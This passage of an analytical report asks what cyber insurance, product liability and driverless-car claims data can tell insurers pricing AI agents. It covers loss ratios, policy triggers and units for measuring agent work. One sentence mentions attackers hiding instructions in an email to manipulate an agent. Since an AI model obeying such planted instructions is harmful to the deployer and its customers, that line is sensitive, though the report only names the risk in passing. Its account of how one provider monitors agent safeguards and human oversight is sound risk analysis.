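Claims studies are better evidence of cost because they start from insurance claims. Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) describes a study by the broker Willis of 5,500 claims from 2013 to January 2026, on which insurers paid about $1 billion. Claims studies can also show differences that an overall average would hide. For example, Chubb's claims data show that severity was stable for small and medium-sized firms but rose sharply for large ones (Insurance Journal, 2026). But each study covers one company's customers, who may not resemble the market.

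It is also unclear how much of a loss appears in insurers' claims records. Willis says that insurance adequately covers more than 95% of the average data breach loss. Trout and colleagues cite 28% for the average breach at an insured business. Willis earns money by arranging cyber policies, while Trout's employer benefits if existing policies look inadequate. They may also have counted different costs. An actuary who wants to know the full cost of a breach would have to resolve this discrepancy before using either company's data.

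Even a count of claims can mislead, because insurers close most cyber claims without paying. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators work together, collects figures from every US-based cyber insurer. NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) shows that insurers closed 28,555 claims without payment and 9,941 with payment. An actuary who treated every closed claim as a paid loss would overestimate the frequency of paid losses almost fourfold. The gap is widest for excess policies, which pay only after a loss has used up the cover beneath them. Insurers closed more than 20 of these claims without payment for each one they paid, probably because customers notify every insurer that might have to pay for a large incident.

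The obvious remedy was for insurers to combine their files. Several large insurers did so through CyberAcuView, which they founded only in 2021. Trout and colleagues blame the delay on competition, since each insurer hoped its own records would give it an advantage in pricing. They say US antitrust law was not the obstacle, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act lets insurers pool claims data. A pool like this can combine claims with the number of policies behind them, which no public database can do. Only members receive the analysis, however, so outsiders can't check it.

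### The ransomware test

Cyber insurance looked very profitable in 2018. Woods and Wolff cite a median loss ratio of 35%, compared with 62% for property and casualty insurance generally. Insurers competed for customers by cutting prices and asking fewer questions about security. Then criminals increasingly turned to ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The cost of an attack came to depend heavily on how long the victim could not operate, so a small manufacturer with few customer records could be hit as hard as a retailer.

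| Year | Average loss ratio | Lowest insurer | Highest insurer | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 33% | Axis, 7% | Liberty Mutual, 63% | – |
| 2019 | 39% | Tokio Marine, 17% | Zurich, 87% | $680 |
| 2020 | 72% | Liberty Mutual, 23% | Sompo, 114% | $685 |
| 2021 | 66% | Arch, 9% | AIG, 131% | $1,288 |
| 2022 | 50% | Nationwide, 13% | Liberty Mutual, 95% | $1,856 |
| 2024 | 49% | Beazley, 9% | Starr, 96% | $1,621 |

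The averages for 2018 to 2022 weight each large insurer's ratio by its premium, using NAIC data that Woods and Wolff compiled. They are approximate because the data omit smaller insurers and some entries are incomplete. The American Academy of Actuaries gives a range of 32% to 66% for the whole market over the five years to 2021, with the highest ratios in 2020 and 2021. The 2024 average, from the rating agency AM Best, covers the whole market. The last column divides the NAIC's total premium for US-based insurers by their number of policies.

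An insurer that needs 35% of its premiums for expenses and profit misses its target once the loss ratio passes 65%. In 2020, AIG, CNA and Sompo each had a loss ratio above 100%, meaning their claims alone exceeded their premiums.

The spread between insurers is at least as informative as the average. In 2021 AIG's ratio was 14 times Arch's, although both sold cyber insurance in the same country. Skill and the mix of customers may explain part of this gap, but the rankings changed too quickly for either to explain all of it. Liberty Mutual had the lowest ratio on the list in 2020 and the highest in 2022. Arch's ratio jumped from 9% to 52% in a year. An insurer that judged its prices by one or two years of its own claims could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

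Insurers responded by charging more and covering less. Total premiums for US-based insurers rose by 75% in 2021, while the number of policies fell by 7%. Insurance Journal's *Cyber Underwriting Changes* (2021) describes an actuarial meeting that year where one speaker put price rises at close to 30%. Another said insurers that used to offer the first $25 million of cover were now talking about $10 million. Premium per policy rose much faster than 30%, so either the mix of policies also changed or prices kept rising after the meeting.

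Cyber insurance prices have since fallen, with eight consecutive quarters of decline by early 2026, even though AM Best puts the 2025 loss ratio at 53%, the first above 50% since the ransomware surge. In that earlier surge, prices rose immediately, a contrast drawn by AM Best's Christopher Graham, quoted in Reinsurance News. Insurers now have far more data than in 2018, yet they are still cutting prices as losses rise. Fred Eslami of AM Best points out in *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand* that many big companies now insure their cyber risk partly or wholly through insurers they own. The NAIC figures leave those insurers out, so the data is losing some of the largest customers.

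### The forensic reports that nobody wrote

After a cyberattack on a company, a forensic firm usually investigates how the attackers got in. The insurer could use the firm's report to learn which safeguard failed, and therefore which safeguards should earn a discount. But customers who sue the company could also use the report. In the US, legal privilege lets a company keep many communications with its lawyers out of court, and it can also cover an investigation that the lawyers direct.

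Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that efforts to preserve this privilege kept forensic reports from being written, or from reaching people who could learn from them. Insurers had helped create the problem. Lawsuits were their main expense in the data breach years, and some found that calling a lawyer early was the best way to reduce it, so many arranged to involve lawyers immediately. This saved money on individual claims, but it meant that insurers knew what an incident cost but often not why it had happened.

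The usual reply is that insurers have found another way to learn about their customers' security. Some have partnered with security and cloud companies that give them direct access to customers' security data. Trout and colleagues add that insurers now largely agree on minimum safeguards, such as a second proof of identity at login. The NAIC cites a 77% drop in average ransom payments among the broker Aon's US clients in 2024, which it attributes to better controls and negotiation.

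These changes may well have helped, but the lower loss ratio is weak evidence that they did. Claims per policy rose from roughly $490 in 2020 (about 72% of the average $685 premium) to roughly $790 in 2024 (about 49% of $1,621). The loss ratio improved because premiums rose faster. Monitoring could still have prevented many losses, since more attacks and changes in the cover customers bought may have pushed claims up. To measure its effect, an insurer would have to compare similar customers with and without monitoring.

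### What carries over to agents

Zhu notes that cyber insurance developed through scenarios, measures of exposure and reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves) before it had much claims history. Insurers of AI agents can start the same way, with low coverage limits and prices based on those for similar risks. They can also use cyber claims to estimate some costs, such as restoring data or notifying customers.

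Cyber data is much less useful for estimating how often agents will cause losses. Many cyber losses begin with an attacker, so the number of claims depends on how many criminals are active, what they can earn and how well firms keep them out. Others don't, such as those from the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024. Many agent losses involve no attacker, including 34 of the 81 harmful generative AI cases in Kumar and colleagues' registry. Controls that keep attackers out, such as a second login check, don't stop an agent that already has permission to delete a database. Cyber data is more relevant when an attacker manipulates the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in an email, but even then the success rate depends on the model and its permissions, which old cyber claims don't record.

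Trout and colleagues think agent insurers have better reasons to pool data than cyber insurers had. A model's error rate is less sensitive than a security report because it contains no personal information and doesn't help attackers. They also expect agent data to go out of date within months, which would make a private collection less valuable. But pooled data would lose value for the same reason. When ransomware arrived, cyber insurers had years of breach claims, which were little help in estimating the cost of a factory shutdown. Pooled agent data could prove similarly inadequate each time developers release a model that fails in new ways.

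If an agent harms customers who might sue, the deployer has the same reason as a hacked company to run the investigation through its lawyers and keep the findings privileged. The insurer is more likely to see a full report if the agent has only wiped the deployer's own files, because there may be nobody to sue the deployer.

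## What product liability claims records can and cannot predict

Product liability insurance pays when a company's product injures people or damages their property. Its claims records go back further than those of cyber insurance, and they include payments, legal costs and a measure of exposure. If an AI agent injures someone, these records are probably the best guide to what the lawsuit will cost. They have been much less reliable for predicting the number of claims, mainly because courts changed the rules and some injuries took decades to appear.

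### Pricing by sales and product class

Insurers usually charge manufacturers a rate per $1,000 of sales that depends on the type of product. *Liability Rules and Insurance Markets* (Halpern and Carr, 1981) lists one large insurer's Canadian rates, which were about 100 times as high for ladders as for clothing. A product class has to be broad enough to produce a useful number of claims, so it can include quite different risks. For example, a ski manufacturer and a tennis racket manufacturer could both fall under sporting goods.

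Sales are easy to count, but the policy also covers accidents with products sold in earlier years. Suppose each ladder in use costs the insurer an average of $5 a year in claims. If a firm sells 10,000 ladders this year and 40,000 older ones are still in use, the insurer should expect $250,000 in claims, or $25 per ladder sold. In Halpern and Carr's notation, the pure premium (the expected claims cost) per product sold is pS × (n + n*) ÷ n, where p is each product's yearly chance of a successful claim, S is the payment per claim, n is this year's sales and n* is the number of older products in use.

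Past claims per sale give the right price as long as the ratio of old products to new ones stays the same. If the firm's sales fall to 5,000 while 45,000 older ladders remain in use, the expected claims are still $250,000, but charging $25 per ladder sold brings in only $125,000.

Few insurers have enough claims in every class, so ISO pools their data. In the late 1970s, it multiplied the first report of a policy year's losses by 1.876 to allow for five years of growth, then by 1.02 for later growth. An initial $1 million therefore became about $1.91 million. ISO also allowed for rising claim costs. In Halpern and Carr's example, losses adjusted for growth are 60% of premiums, the insurer's target is 55%, and claim costs rise by 5% a year for two years. The insurer needs to raise its rates by about 20.3%, since (0.60 ÷ 0.55) × 1.05² ≈ 1.203.

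The trend in claim costs is easy to misread when the number of claims is growing. *General Liability Ratemaking* (McManus, 1980), an account of ISO's methods, illustrates this with a model. In the model, about 53% of claims are small and settle immediately, while the rest are 20 times as large and take four years to settle. The cost of every claim rises by 10% a year. If the number of claims rises by 30% in 1974, the average payment that year falls by 2.9%, because insurers pay the extra small claims first. In 1978, when the extra large claims settle, the average payment rises by 24.6%.

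ISO had seen average payments fall like this in medical malpractice insurance while other evidence suggested that costs were rising quickly. It switched to grouping claims by policy year and including reserves. Insurers of AI agents could easily make the same mistake, because agent use is growing fast and small losses, such as mistaken refunds, will probably settle first.

Even with pooled data, underwriters priced much of this insurance by judgment. McManus says ISO's standard rates applied to less than half of the premium for standalone product liability policies, while Halpern and Carr cite an estimate of about 20% for US product liability. ISO had to redraw its product classes in 1974 because many new products did not fit the existing classes. It reused old claims where it could match them to a new class, but set most rates for the newly created classes by judgment.

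### What the surveys of the 1970s found

By the mid-1970s, US manufacturers were complaining that product liability insurance had become expensive or hard to get. In April 1976, the federal government set up the Interagency Task Force on Product Liability, which commissioned separate studies of the law, manufacturers and insurers. The study of insurers, McKinsey & Company's *Product liability* (1977), drew on 141 interviews and the underwriting files of six large insurers.

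The Task Force concluded that "comprehensive data are not available" on claims costs, payments or reserves. Insurers sold product liability as part of a general liability package and had not kept separate records for it. ISO began collecting separate figures only in June 1977. Insurers may also lack separate records of AI claims paid under silent coverage, where a policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI.

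ISO also surveyed closed claims, which are those the insurer has finished paying or has decided not to pay. It collected details of more than 24,000 claims that 23 insurers closed between July 1976 and March 1977. For each claim, it recorded the payment, the insurer's expenses and how far the dispute went in the legal system. Halpern and Carr reproduce an early analysis of 1,085 bodily injury claims, and the table below leaves out only the three that went to arbitration.

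| How the claim ended | Claims | Claims with a payment | Average payment, if any | Average handling and defence cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lawsuit | 88 | 56 | $1,829 | $305 |
| Settled before trial | 789 | 655 | $14,358 | $4,552 |
| Settled during trial | 40 | 36 | $32,961 | $12,136 |
| Court verdict | 165 | 39 | $48,538 | $7,441 |

Insurers paid nothing in 126 of the 165 cases that reached a verdict, but still had to defend them. Across all 165, they spent an average of $7,441 per case on handling and defence and paid out an average of $11,473.

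The average payment for successful injury claims was $15,978 in the early analysis but $5,443 in the final report. The early sample must have contained more expensive claims, and an actuary who relied on it would have overestimated severity almost threefold. Halpern and Carr add that it is hard to tell how well even the full survey represented the industry.

The survey was still useful for checking common beliefs about legal costs. Halpern and Carr repeat an estimate that 80% of the money insurers paid out on these claims went on lawyers and costs. ISO found that insurers spent 35 cents on handling claims for every dollar they paid to claimants. If claimants' own lawyers took a third of that dollar, lawyers and costs accounted for only about half of what insurers spent.

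Closed-claim surveys leave out open claims, which tend to be larger, and some leave out much more. ISO limited a 1994 survey to claims with payments of at least $75,000. *The 1997 Texas Liability Insurance Closed Claim Annual Report* excludes property damage, so a report on AI agents with the same exclusion would omit most losses like the Replit deletion.

A survey lasting a few months also can't show how long an insurer will keep paying on one year's policies. *Product Liability* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, used ISO data on policies issued from 1972 to 1974. After ten years, insurers had made only 62% of the payments they would make by the sixteenth year, when they were still paying.

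Recent state data can be volatile too. The Missouri Department of Insurance found that the average payment on closed product liability claims rose from $26,503 in 2021 to $205,458 in 2022, probably because of a few very large claims. Between 2013 and 2022, the average time to close a paid claim ranged from 13 to 46 months.

### More claims without more accidents

The Task Force's industry study surveyed 337 manufacturers, whose new claims rose from an average of 4.3 per firm in 1971 to 11.4 in 1975. The firms estimated that their insurance cost per $1,000 of sales rose 280% between 1971 and 1976. The true increase was probably larger, because their average deductible more than quadrupled over the same period.

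The study found no clear trend in the number or severity of injuries. Its accident data were limited, and the workplace figures ended in 1972. But if accidents were roughly constant, a growing share of them must have led to claims.

The law had made claims easier to win. Under a negligence rule, injured people have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Under strict liability, they only have to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury. Several important US states had adopted strict liability by the early 1970s. Halpern and Carr don't attribute the whole increase to this change, but they give other evidence of how much the legal system matters. A Canadian manufacturer's insurer charged a rate three times as high for ladders exported to the US as for ladders sold in Canada. For abrasives, the US rate was 10.7 times as high, mainly because the two countries treated workplace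 injuries differently.

Insurers of AI agents can't simply apply past claim rates for products, because the same agent could produce very different numbers of successful claims depending on which legal rule courts apply. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) say US courts might apply negligence, product liability, or the rule that makes employers responsible for their employees' actions. Some of the co-authors work for the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa, which could benefit from the new demand for insurance that the report predicts, but this legal point is sound. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software, may create further differences between countries.

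### Asbestos and losses that took decades to appear

Builders and shipyards used asbestos as insulation for much of the twentieth century. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos fibres, usually appears 20 to 50 years after a worker inhales them. Until 1974, the Insurance Services Office (ISO) tracked the growth of general liability losses for only 63 months and treated the 63-month total as final. By 1980, its product liability data covered 111 months, or just over nine years, which was still far too short a period for asbestos.

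A longer record of ordinary claims would not have helped insurers predict asbestos losses. If a 1955 policy had no asbestos losses after five years, multiplying zero by any development factor would still give zero.

Courts then made the losses larger. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against asbestos manufacturers that had failed to warn an insulation worker of the danger. In *Keene v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), another appeals court held that an insurer could be liable under any policy in force at any time between a worker's first exposure and the appearance of the disease. Insurers now faced claims under policies they had priced and sold decades earlier.

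Estimates of US insurers' total asbestos losses kept rising. At one point, the rating agency AM Best raised its estimate by $10 billion to $85 billion, according to Insurance Insider's *AM Best: Industry to take $85bn hit from asbestos losses*. By 2016 the estimate was $100 billion, and Carrier Management (2016) quotes AM Best saying there was "no way of knowing where the end is".

AM Best kept its estimate of insurers' asbestos losses at $100 billion in December 2025 and calculated that insurers had yet to pay or reserve about $3 billion of it. The estimate may be too low. Insurers recognised another $1.5 billion in asbestos losses in 2024, 37.3% more than the year before, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Asbestos losses hit five-year high with a surge to $1.5bn*. Two more years at that rate would use up the $3 billion.

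Even the current asbestos reserves are uncertain. AM Best puts them at $14.5 billion, while Risk & Insurance's *P&C Insurers Face Mounting Asbestos Claims Despite Shrinking Reserves* (2025) cites $12.37 billion from S&P Global Market Intelligence. S&P also found a smaller increase in losses for 2024, nearly 29%.

### The liability crisis of the 1980s

In the mid-1980s, liability insurance became much more expensive or unavailable for many US businesses. ISO's recommended product liability rates had already nearly tripled between 1974 and 1976. They were fairly stable until 1983, then more than doubled by 1988 and fell by 27% over the next two years.

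Insurers blamed the courts for the crisis, while trial lawyers and consumer advocates blamed the insurance industry, which some accused of exaggerating the crisis. GAO (1989) noted that the crisis had drawn attention to the number and size of damage awards and led to much debate about limiting them.

GAO's 1991 report contains evidence for both explanations. Claims reported to ISO rose from 14.7 per $100,000 of premium in 1978 to 32.9 in 1984. The average cost of a claim rose 91% between 1979 and 1988, but much of this was general inflation, since consumer prices rose about 63%. But insurers had also been charging relatively little in the late 1970s, when competition was strong and they could earn high returns by investing premiums before paying claims. By 1984 those returns had dropped and claims had increased.

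The timing suggests that low prices in the earlier years made the later increases sharper. Claims had been rising since at least 1978, but ISO's rates did not rise until 1983. Part of that delay was unavoidable because ISO had to wait for claims data. The evidence is also imperfect because GAO did not check the reliability of ISO's figures, and it describes the claim rate as relative to premiums in one place and to claim losses in another. Even so, an actuary should not treat past premiums as a measure of past risk, since they also depended on interest rates and competition.

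### Occurrence and claims-made policies

Some reformers wanted to limit old claims by law, and the Task Force recommended a modified ten-year time limit on product liability suits (Geisel 1977). Insurers could also limit their exposure to old claims by changing the trigger, the event that makes a policy pay.

An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during the policy year, even if the claim arrives much later. Halpern and Carr give the example of a company that makes gears for aircraft engines. If a plane crashes this year and investigators take several years to trace the cause to a gear, this year's insurer has to pay. A claims-made policy covers claims that people make during the policy year, usually as long as the harm happened after an agreed date.

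Suppose an AI agent unlawfully rejects a job applicant in 2026 and the applicant sues the deployer in 2029. If the deployer buys occurrence policies, its 2026 insurer would have to pay, having set its price three years before the claim. With claims-made policies, the 2029 insurer would pay, and it could use three more years of claims and court decisions to set its price.

Insurers that write occurrence policies also bear the risk that claim costs will rise before they pay. The Insurance Information Institute's *Increasing Inflation on Liability Insurance* (2025) estimates that increasing inflation had added $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion to US product liability losses under these policies by the end of 2024.

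In 1986, ISO introduced a claims-made version of its standard general liability policy. Most general liability insurers kept using the occurrence version, while claims-made policies became standard for professional liability and later for cyber.

Claims-made policies reduce uncertainty for the insurer partly by passing it to the customer. If the deployer's 2029 insurer excludes AI, the deployer may have no cover for the 2026 rejection unless it has bought extra time to report claims under an earlier policy. Claims-made policies can also look cheaper at first than they turn out to be. If a new policy excludes harm from before its start date, its first-year claims can come only from harm done and reported that year. An insurer that based its long-term price for discrimination claims on that year would probably charge far too little.

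### Which agent losses surface quickly

Deployers usually notice deleted databases and service outages within hours. A wrong payment may go unnoticed for a few weeks, for example until an unpaid supplier complains. An insurer could probably learn about most of these losses and their cost within a year or two, unless the deployer's customers sue.

Harm from bad advice can take years to surface. If an agent misreads a tax rule, its deployer may find out only when the tax authority audits the return. Discrimination is also hard to spot, because a rejected applicant can't see how the agent treated other applicants. Injuries are often obvious immediately, but lawsuits over them can take years. Trout and colleagues point to wrongful death suits from 2025 and 2026 as a sign that the most severe AI losses are getting worse.

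Software written by agents could create a problem like that of the older ladders. An agent might write code with a security flaw that attackers discover three years later. If the insurer measured exposure only by the agent's work in the current year, it would miss the older code still in use.

By the time slow claims settle, the agents involved may be obsolete. Trout and colleagues say the length of tasks that agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would increase more than 500-fold while a claim took three years to settle.

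The first usable claims records for agents will therefore probably consist mostly of deletions, outages and wrong payments. Insurers should price these separately from claims over advice, discrimination and injury, which take longer to appear. Otherwise, they could mistake the absence of those slower claims for a lack of risk.

The table compares the records available for AI incidents, cyber losses and product liability.

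| | AI incident databases | Cyber records | Product liability claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Rarely included | Included in insurers' files but often missing from public breach data | Payments, reserves and defence costs |
| Denominator | None | Number of policies in insurers' data; none in public breach databases | Sales, which miss older products still in use |
| Cause | Based on public accounts; often unclear or disputed | Type of attack often known, but lawyers may keep the forensic findings private | Investigated in disputes, but few cases reach a verdict |
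| Delay | Some incidents surface months later; final costs seldom follow | Restoration costs emerge quickly; lawsuits can take years | Often years, and decades for asbestos |
| Selection bias | Favours newsworthy failures and, for agents, published security research | Public data favour stolen personal records; insurers' data omit many large firms that insure themselves | Omits self-insured firms and harm that nobody claims for |

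## Measuring how much work agents do

An insurer that covers ladders can divide its claims by ladder sales. An insurer that covers AI agents needs a similar unit, called an exposure base, and has to choose it early because it can't later count activity that nobody logged.

A good exposure base rises in proportion to expected losses, so a customer with twice as much of it costs about twice as much to insure. The insurer should also be able to collect the figure cheaply and verify it, and customers shouldn't be able to reduce it without reducing the risk. Miles driven track car losses fairly well, because more driving means more chances to crash. But insurers long relied on drivers' own estimates of their mileage, which are cheap to collect but which drivers can easily understate.

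### Seven possible units

Insurers already collect firms' revenue figures, but revenue tracks agent losses poorly because a firm can double its use of agents without selling more. The number of employees with a licence for an AI tool (staff seats) is little better, because one engineer may run a dozen agents overnight while a colleague with the same licence never uses the tool.

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies already meter them for billing. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) uses them to price the risk that subscribers use more computing power than their fees cover. Tokens suit that purpose because they measure the seller's costs, but they are a poor measure of damage, since an agent can use a million tokens summarising reports and a few dozen deleting a database. Trout and colleagues add that reasoning models, which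 work through a problem in writing before they answer, can use orders of magnitude more tokens for slightly better results. If premiums were based on tokens, a customer that switched to a reasoning model could pay more for a safer agent.

Spending on AI has the same weakness, and it can also depend far more on the payment plan than on the amount of work done. Gomes describes a subscriber, on a plan that costs at most $200 a month, who was charged about $1,800 in two days because a configuration error sent the work to a pay-per-use account.

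A tool call is one request by an agent to use other software, for instance to search a database, run code or send an email. Counting tool calls comes closer to measuring what an insurer cares about, because agents change things through their tools, but the count gives a search and a deletion equal weight. Completed tasks can differ just as much, from booking a table to rewriting a payroll system. Agent-hours include time an agent spends waiting for a slow website.

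The most promising unit is the write action, weighted by the value it can affect. A write action changes something, such as a record or a bank balance, and the weighting makes an edit to the live payroll system count for far more than an edit to a test copy. An agent that only reads could still cause harm by showing a patient's records to the wrong person, so Xu and colleagues' pricing method seems too strong in assuming that such an agent can never cause a claim. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude rate groups of agent actions for risk from 1 to 10. Retrieving and displaying patient records averaged 4.4, higher than the 3.6 for deploying fixes to live web applications.

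Weighted write actions are also the hardest of the seven to collect:

| Unit | How an insurer could check it | How it could change while the risk stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Audited accounts | The firm raises its prices |
| Staff seats | Software invoices | Employees share a licence |
| Tokens | The AI provider's bill | The firm switches to a wordier model |
| Tool calls | Logs from the provider or deployer | The agent puts 100 searches into one script |
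| Completed tasks | The deployer's own records | The deployer merges ten tasks into one |
| Agent-hours | Start and finish times in logs | A faster model does the same work |
| Weighted write actions | Logs from each system the agent can change, plus a valuation of that system | One command replaces 1,000 separate edits, or the deployer undervalues its data |

### How the choice of unit changes the price

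Suppose an insurer covers two firms. Firm A's agents run a million read-only queries a year to answer 100,000 questions from staff. The firm has a 2% chance of a data leak costing $1 million, so its expected loss is $20,000. Firm B's agents make 200,000 changes a year to live databases, each a separate task. One change in 100,000 goes wrong and costs $200,000, so its expected loss is $400,000.

The insurer knows only that the two firms together should cost $420,000, not these separate figures, and it divides the total between them using one of the units. The table is based on assumed revenue of $90 million for A and $30 million for B, and assumed use of 2,000 tokens per query and 4,000 per change.

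| Unit | Firm A | Firm B | A's pure premium | B's pure premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | $350,000 | $70,000 |
| Revenue | $90 million | $30 million | $315,000 | $105,000 |
| Tokens | 2 billion | 0.8 billion | $300,000 | $120,000 |
| Completed tasks | 100,000 | 200,000 | $140,000 | $280,000 |
| Write actions | 0 | 200,000 | $0 | $420,000 |
| *Expected loss* | | | *$20,000* | *$400,000* |

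Firm A looks like the bigger risk when measured by tool calls, revenue or tokens, but Firm B does when measured by tasks or write actions. Pricing by write actions comes closest to the right answer, though it covers Firm A's data leaks without charging for them. An insurer could fix that by adding a small separate charge for access to sensitive data.

The insurer would lose money if it charged by the number of tool calls, even though the total premium looks right at first. Firm A would see that $350,000 is far too much for its risk and leave. The insurer would then collect $70,000 from Firm B and expect to pay $400,000.

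Weighting matters when a third firm is added. If Firm C also makes 200,000 changes a year, but only to test copies worth almost nothing, it would pay as much as Firm B under an unweighted count. Xu and colleagues simulated a set of customers and found that a flat price per product made the low-risk ones overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. The researchers chose the customers and the loss rules, so the simulation shows how the subsidy arises but gives little evidence of its size in a real market.

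### What AI companies can see

Insurers could get usage figures from model providers. Trout and colleagues compare this to the devices that report driving behaviour to car insurers. Their list of useful data includes the model version, the number of requests that the provider's filters blocked, how often an agent writes to outside systems, moves money or runs code, and whether a person approved those actions.

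The Anthropic study shows some of what one provider can already measure. It sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public programming interface in late 2025 and early 2026. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them. Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73% as having a person involved in some way, and 0.8% as irreversible.

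The 0.8% figure is a share of tool calls, and one task can involve many of them. If each task took 50 calls and irreversible ones occurred at random, about a third of tasks would include at least one (1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 33%). Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain tasks, which would make the true share lower. Anthropic can't calculate that share because it can't reliably tell which calls belong to the same task. Long tasks also contribute more calls to the sample than short ones.

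Irreversible actions are not the same as expensive ones, either. The study's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which usually costs nothing. The Replit deletion turned out to be reversible, but it would have been very expensive if the backup had failed.

Some of the activity wasn't real work. Anthropic couldn't separate live use from tests, and it believes that many of the most alarming actions were security evaluations. It also couldn't confirm that financial trades ordered by Claude took place. An insurer that used these counts as exposure would charge customers for testing their agents, which would discourage testing when the insurer should encourage it.

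The supervision figures are probably too high. In manual checks, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates as an upper limit. A person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

Even for one customer, the risk of a tool call can change as people get used to the agent. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, newcomers let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns instead of 5%. An insurer would need claims data to tell whether they are supervising more efficiently or catching mistakes later.

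Model providers can supply part of an exposure measure. They know which model a customer runs and which commands the model issues, but they often can't tell whether a command reached a live system or what that system is worth. The deployer has to supply the rest, and many deployers use models from more than one provider.

### Incidents against usage, 2023 to 2025

AIUC, Trout's employer, has tried to build a public measure for AI similar to road deaths per mile. AIUC would benefit from evidence that AI is becoming easier to insure, but Trout and colleagues are open about the measure's problems.

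They built an incident index from four sets of figures:

- generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database
- US-centred data on lawsuits over generative AI
- an average of OpenAI's figures for content moderation, complaints under the EU's Digital Services Act, and reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children
- an average of Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and reports to the same centre

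The usage index combined monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed across the industry, and business spending on access to models. The team divided each series by its 2023 value and averaged the results, counting business spending twice because the other four series mostly reflect consumer use.

By 2025, the incident index had risen to 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19.26 times. Incidents per unit of usage therefore appeared to fall to 19.6% of their 2023 level, a drop of about 80%.

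The team then recalculated the ratio, leaving out one series at a time. The 2025 figure ranged from 11.2% without ChatGPT's users to 30.9% without the AI Incident Database. With two series left out, the ratio still fell in 35 of 36 versions. The exception left out both the database and the lawsuits, so the incident index rested only on the two companies' disclosures, which have little or no data for 2023, and rose to 145.8 times its starting level.

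The method as described can't produce all of these numbers, so 19.6% is at best a rough estimate. Removing one of four figures that average 3.77 can raise the average to 5.03 at most, even if the removed figure is zero, but the incident index reached 5.94 without the AI Incident Database. AIUC may have used an extra step to include the series with no 2023 data. The direction of the result doesn't depend on this discrepancy, because business spending on models rose 25-fold while incidents in the database roughly doubled and lawsuits roughly tripled.

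The ratio depends heavily on which two figures are used to calculate it. The only comparison that takes both from one company uses OpenAI's moderation figures and ChatGPT messages. From 2024 to 2025, the moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only 12.5%. Trout and colleagues suggest that OpenAI got better at detecting violations, which would hide some of the improvement. That is plausible, but these figures don't show how much of the growth came from better detection.

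The paper calls the validity of the incident index weak because the index mixes actual harm, misuse that companies blocked, and harm alleged in court. The usage index leaves out models that firms run themselves, and its token count includes the AI that Google builds into ordinary searches. Both indices cover only three years and mostly reflect people chatting with AI, so an insurer can't use them to estimate how often agents cause losses.

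The exercise does support charging by usage. Suppose an insurer had charged each firm a fixed price since 2023, and its customers' usage and incidents had followed the two indices. Incidents per unit of usage would have fallen by 80%, but incidents per firm would have risen 3.77-fold, so the insurer would have charged far too little. Trout and colleagues add that, in the experience of AIUC's partners, a company's AI usage tends to jump when it moves from a trial to live use. That can easily happen during a policy year.

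### Claims per million miles

Driverless cars have much better data. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare its liability claims per mile with those of human drivers. The human baseline came from more than 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles of private driving, adjusted to match the zip codes where Waymo operated.

The first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles. Waymo had no injury claims and 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, against 3.26 for human drivers. At that mileage, 0.78 per million is only three claims. A 2024 update covered 25.3 million miles, with nine property damage claims and two injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) gives the reductions relative to human drivers as 88% for property damage and 92% for injury,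 or 86% and 90% relative to newer human-driven cars with modern driver assistance.

Waymo had two injury claims over a distance for which the human baseline implies about 25, so even this small count is evidence of a lower rate. If Waymo's true rate implied seven claims, the chance of seeing two or fewer would be only about 3%, and seven would still be about 72% below the human baseline. Late claims could narrow the gap.

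The human mileage is less certain than Waymo's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out that the first study relied on estimates of how far insured people drove each year, which may be inaccurate. But such errors can't explain most of the difference, because people would need to have driven more than four times as far as estimated to bring the human rate down from 3.26 to 0.78.

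Waymo's larger and more recent figures count crashes instead of claims. In September 2026, it reported 82% fewer injury-causing crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Its cars had driven 271 million miles. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, adds that the difference was greater for pedestrians and cyclists.

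An independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

The table compares these results with the rate Jang calculated from crash reports to the US road safety regulator. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published percentages.

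| Event counted | Driverless miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage claims, first study | 3.8 million | 0.78 | 3.26 |
| Property damage claims, 2024 update | 25.3 million | 0.36 | About 3.0 |
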